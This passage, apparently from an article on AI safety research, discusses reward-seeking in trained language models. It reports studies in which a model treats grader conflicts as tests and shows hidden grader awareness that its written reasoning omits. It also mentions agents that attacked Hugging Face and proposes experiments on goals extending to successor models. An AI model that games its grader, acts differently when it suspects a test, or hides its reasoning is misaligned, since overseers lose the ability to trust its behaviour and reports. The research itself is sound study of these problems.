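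Suppose training rewards a model 1,000 times. With ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn about 100 of those rewards. With 1,000 environments, it can earn about one. The habit of working out what the grader will score highly can earn rewards in every environment.

This argument also applies to motives other than reward-seeking. A model that sincerely tried to do what its developers wanted would succeed in many environments, falling behind only where graders rewarded something else. A model that sought reward in order to gain power later would also succeed. If the hypothesis is right, training in varied environments favours general motives over narrow habits, but other features of training must determine which general motive a model acquires.

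Reward-seeking is also hard to detect just by giving a model a task where what the grader rewards conflicts with what the user wants. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated such a conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted.

Written reasoning is also an incomplete guide, because a model can take its grader into account without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, which monitored the model's internal activations and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. This limitation also applies to METR's account of why agents attacked Hugging Face, which depends on written reasoning.

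Højmark and colleagues' method is less exposed to this problem because it measures what a model does under different beliefs. They suggest using it to study other tendencies. Researchers could, for instance, teach one copy of a model that its successor will share its goals and teach another copy that its successor won't. If only the first copy gave up some of its score to help the successor, that would be evidence of a goal that extends beyond the current task.
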